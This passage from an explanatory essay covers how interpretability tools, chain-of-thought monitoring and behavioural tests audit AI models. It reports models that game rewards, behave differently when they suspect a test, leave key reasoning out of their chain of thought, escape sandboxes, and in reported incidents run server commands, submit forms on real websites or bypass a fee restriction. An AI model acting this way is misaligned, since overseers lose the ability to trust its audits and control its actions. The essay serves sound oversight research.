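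The lens also detected problems that had been deliberately trained into models. In the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to please reward models, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even when the user asked for 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. But the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have seen them listed with "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and might not have found them suspicious.

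In a second test with a planted problem, researchers trained a model on documents about cheating at programming tasks, then let it learn to cheat by reinforcement learning. As the model began to answer ordinary coding requests, its readouts contained words such as "secretly" and "trick". These words had already appeared after the training on documents, before any reinforcement learning. The documents may have given the model a disposition to cheat, or they may only have made concepts related to cheating more active, and the readout would look the same in either case.

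### Turning activations into sentences

Other methods describe an activation in ordinary prose, which can express a relation such as "the user is trying to trick the assistant". One approach trains a second language model to answer questions about activations. Another, the natural-language autoencoder, trains two language models together. One turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both models receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate.

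A natural language autoencoder resembles a sparse autoencoder (SAE) but produces a paragraph of English instead of a list of features, so it needs no feature dictionary or labels. Anthropic used one to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it.

The reward depends on how well the activation is reconstructed, and a description can improve the reconstruction without being entirely true. Suppose the description is "a doctor suspects that this is a test", but the activation is related only to tests, not to doctors. The part about the test may be enough for a good reconstruction, and the mention of a doctor will lower the score only a little. An auditor can't tell from the text which half to believe. The two language models could also come to use a phrase as a private signal whose meaning a human reader wouldn't guess.

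Gurnee and colleagues say that the main risk of these methods is confabulation, and that they need more compute than the J-lens, which they see as a better-grounded complement. An auditor can compare the results of the two, and can also change the activation to see whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies. The second check is stronger, but it takes a separate experiment for each claim.

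### What awareness of tests does to the results

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and both its internal and its behavioural results show why awareness of tests has become such a problem. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the behavioural audit, and a judge gave it a score from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connected this awareness to a concrete choice the model made. The share of transcripts with such a score was 43%, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. (The 29% for Mythos Preview comes from an earlier measurement, so the two figures don't show a trend.)

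Anthropic also put the model in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a program away from other systems. It could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

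| Model | Audit transcripts where awareness of a test shaped a choice | Scenarios where the model went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. It might therefore stay in the sandbox because it detects that it is being tested, which would be a case of the identical-behaviour problem. The table gives some reason to doubt this explanation. Between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, escapes fell by more than four fifths while measured awareness hardly changed, so something other than awareness probably caused most of that drop. However, the escape and awareness figures come from different tests, and a model might be much better at recognising a sandbox than an audit conversation.

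If a model can tell when it is being tested, a clean audit record is weaker evidence of good behavior, even if the model is honest about everything else. Suppose a model passes 1,000 audits. If all of them count, its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. If 43% don't count because the model was behaving well for the test, the remaining 570 support an upper limit of only about 0.5%. That difference is small if the 570 are typical, but they may be audits that gave the model no reason to misbehave and so no sign that it was being tested. In that case, they provide very little evidence about how the model acts when it does have a reason to misbehave.

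Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often awareness occurs but gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, it changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. This seems right, and the blackmail experiment on Sonnet 4.5 is a good example of what such an estimate would look like. That experiment required directions for a few dozen words, which is far less than solving polysemanticity.

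### How much the internal evidence counted

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The definition does not require the developer to explain how the system works inside. The argument could rest on tests, or on safeguards that would hold even if the system were hostile.

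Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is organised in much this way, with eight main claims about misalignment. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to produce misalignment, an analysis of how it trained the models, and its assessment of the finished models. Anthropic also claims that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if the model were misaligned.

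In an argument like this, internal evidence competes with everything else. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has such a hidden fault, and a 40% chance that the safeguards would fail if it did. The risk is then 0.8%. Better interpretability might halve the 2%, but better safeguards might halve the 40%, and the result would be 0.4% either way. (These numbers are invented, and the two factors may not be independent, since a model clever enough to hide a fault may be good at defeating safeguards.)

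In August, Anthropic raised its overall assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) rates the risk as "low rather than very low", and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which models did something wrong during cybersecurity evaluations. The internal evidence about earlier models, including the hidden awareness of tests, had been compatible with a rating of "very low".

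Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) keeps the rating at "low" and refers to the August report for the reasoning. Anthropic also rated Mythos 5.2 "low", based on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external tests and interpretability research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on that system card, tentatively agrees. It notes that Anthropic now argues by listing what has changed since the previous report, and that the greater capabilities of Mythos 5.2 weaken some of the original claims, including the claim that Anthropic's assessment would have revealed a severe hidden fault. Anthropic stands by its conclusion because several other arguments support it. The commentary raises the concern that a series of such small allowances could keep an argument in use after it has stopped being credible.

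*Claude Mythos*, an earlier commentary, explains that Anthropic initially withheld Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding security holes. This decision didn't depend on the model's alignment, and capabilities of this kind can be seen from a model's behavior, without examining its internals.

### Reading what models write

The main alternative to looking inside a model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI relies heavily on this method. In August 2026, it announced that it was expanding its monitoring. Until then, it had concentrated on internal use of its best models and on their largest training runs because it considered these the most dangerous.

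A great advantage of chain-of-thought monitoring is that the text is already in English. Its weakness is that the model may leave out what matters, as Mythos Preview did with its thoughts about graders. Rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks can make this worse, just as training against an interpretability scan can.

OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally let some of the AI graders that set rewards for its recent models see the models' reasoning, as Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains. Anthropic had made the same mistake in 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI found no clear sign that its models' reasoning had become less informative, and the outside reviewer mostly agreed, but the company couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

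Internal methods could help here by showing when the written reasoning leaves something out. Gurnee and colleagues came close to this in an experiment where they made Claude begin its answer by choosing an option it had previously rejected. In 88% of cases it defended the choice without objection, but the word "BUT" was prominent in the readout. Someone who read only the answer would have thought the model agreed with the choice.

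### Repairing behaviour

A model's internals can also help to explain why a repair works. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained it to answer with a thoughtful reflection on its principles. Although they never trained it to behave differently in the tasks themselves, its average score for dishonesty about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1, in tests without interruptions.

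After the training, words such as "ethical" and "truth" appeared more often in the readouts. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words, the dishonesty score rose to 0.22, nearly its original level. The same removal had no effect on the untrained model. In a second test, on deceptive role-play, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement.

The lens played no part in the training, so a developer could use this repair without any interpretability. The lens provided evidence that the improvement came from the model's reasoning and not just from a change in how it phrased its reports. A developer who wants to use the lens as a monitor should be a little cautious about this technique, because it fills the readout with reassuring words, and they would have to repeat the removal experiment to know whether a later model still acts on them.

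### Failures that came to light through behaviour

Several of the year's failures were found without interpretability. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks. When some OpenAI staff began using the model, it failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not covered. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access.

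In August, OpenAI said that it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). It was also tightening its sandboxes, network access and permissions, which would limit the damage from a misbehaving model even if the company didn't know why it misbehaved. A single clear case of misbehavior, whatever its source, may be enough to show that a model has a fault, so the argument for examining a model's internals is much stronger when tests find nothing wrong.

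Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal in the cases it has "identified to date".

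That qualification applies to every incident mentioned here, because nobody can count unnoticed failures. To estimate how many there were, developers would need to compare the results of two detection methods, much as ecologists compare two catches to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose behavioural monitoring finds 20 bad episodes, a separate search of the same sessions with internal tools finds 15, and 5 episodes are on both lists. The behavioural monitor then caught a third of the episodes that the internal tools found. If it catches a third of all episodes, there were 60, and the two methods together missed 30 of them.

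This estimate assumes that the methods miss different failures. If both tend to catch the poorly hidden failures and miss the well-hidden ones, the true number is higher than the estimate, and the overlap between the lists won't reveal this. Such lists would still be worth publishing, with neither team seeing the other's results until the end. They would show how many failures developers find only by looking inside a model, which a collection of striking examples can't show.
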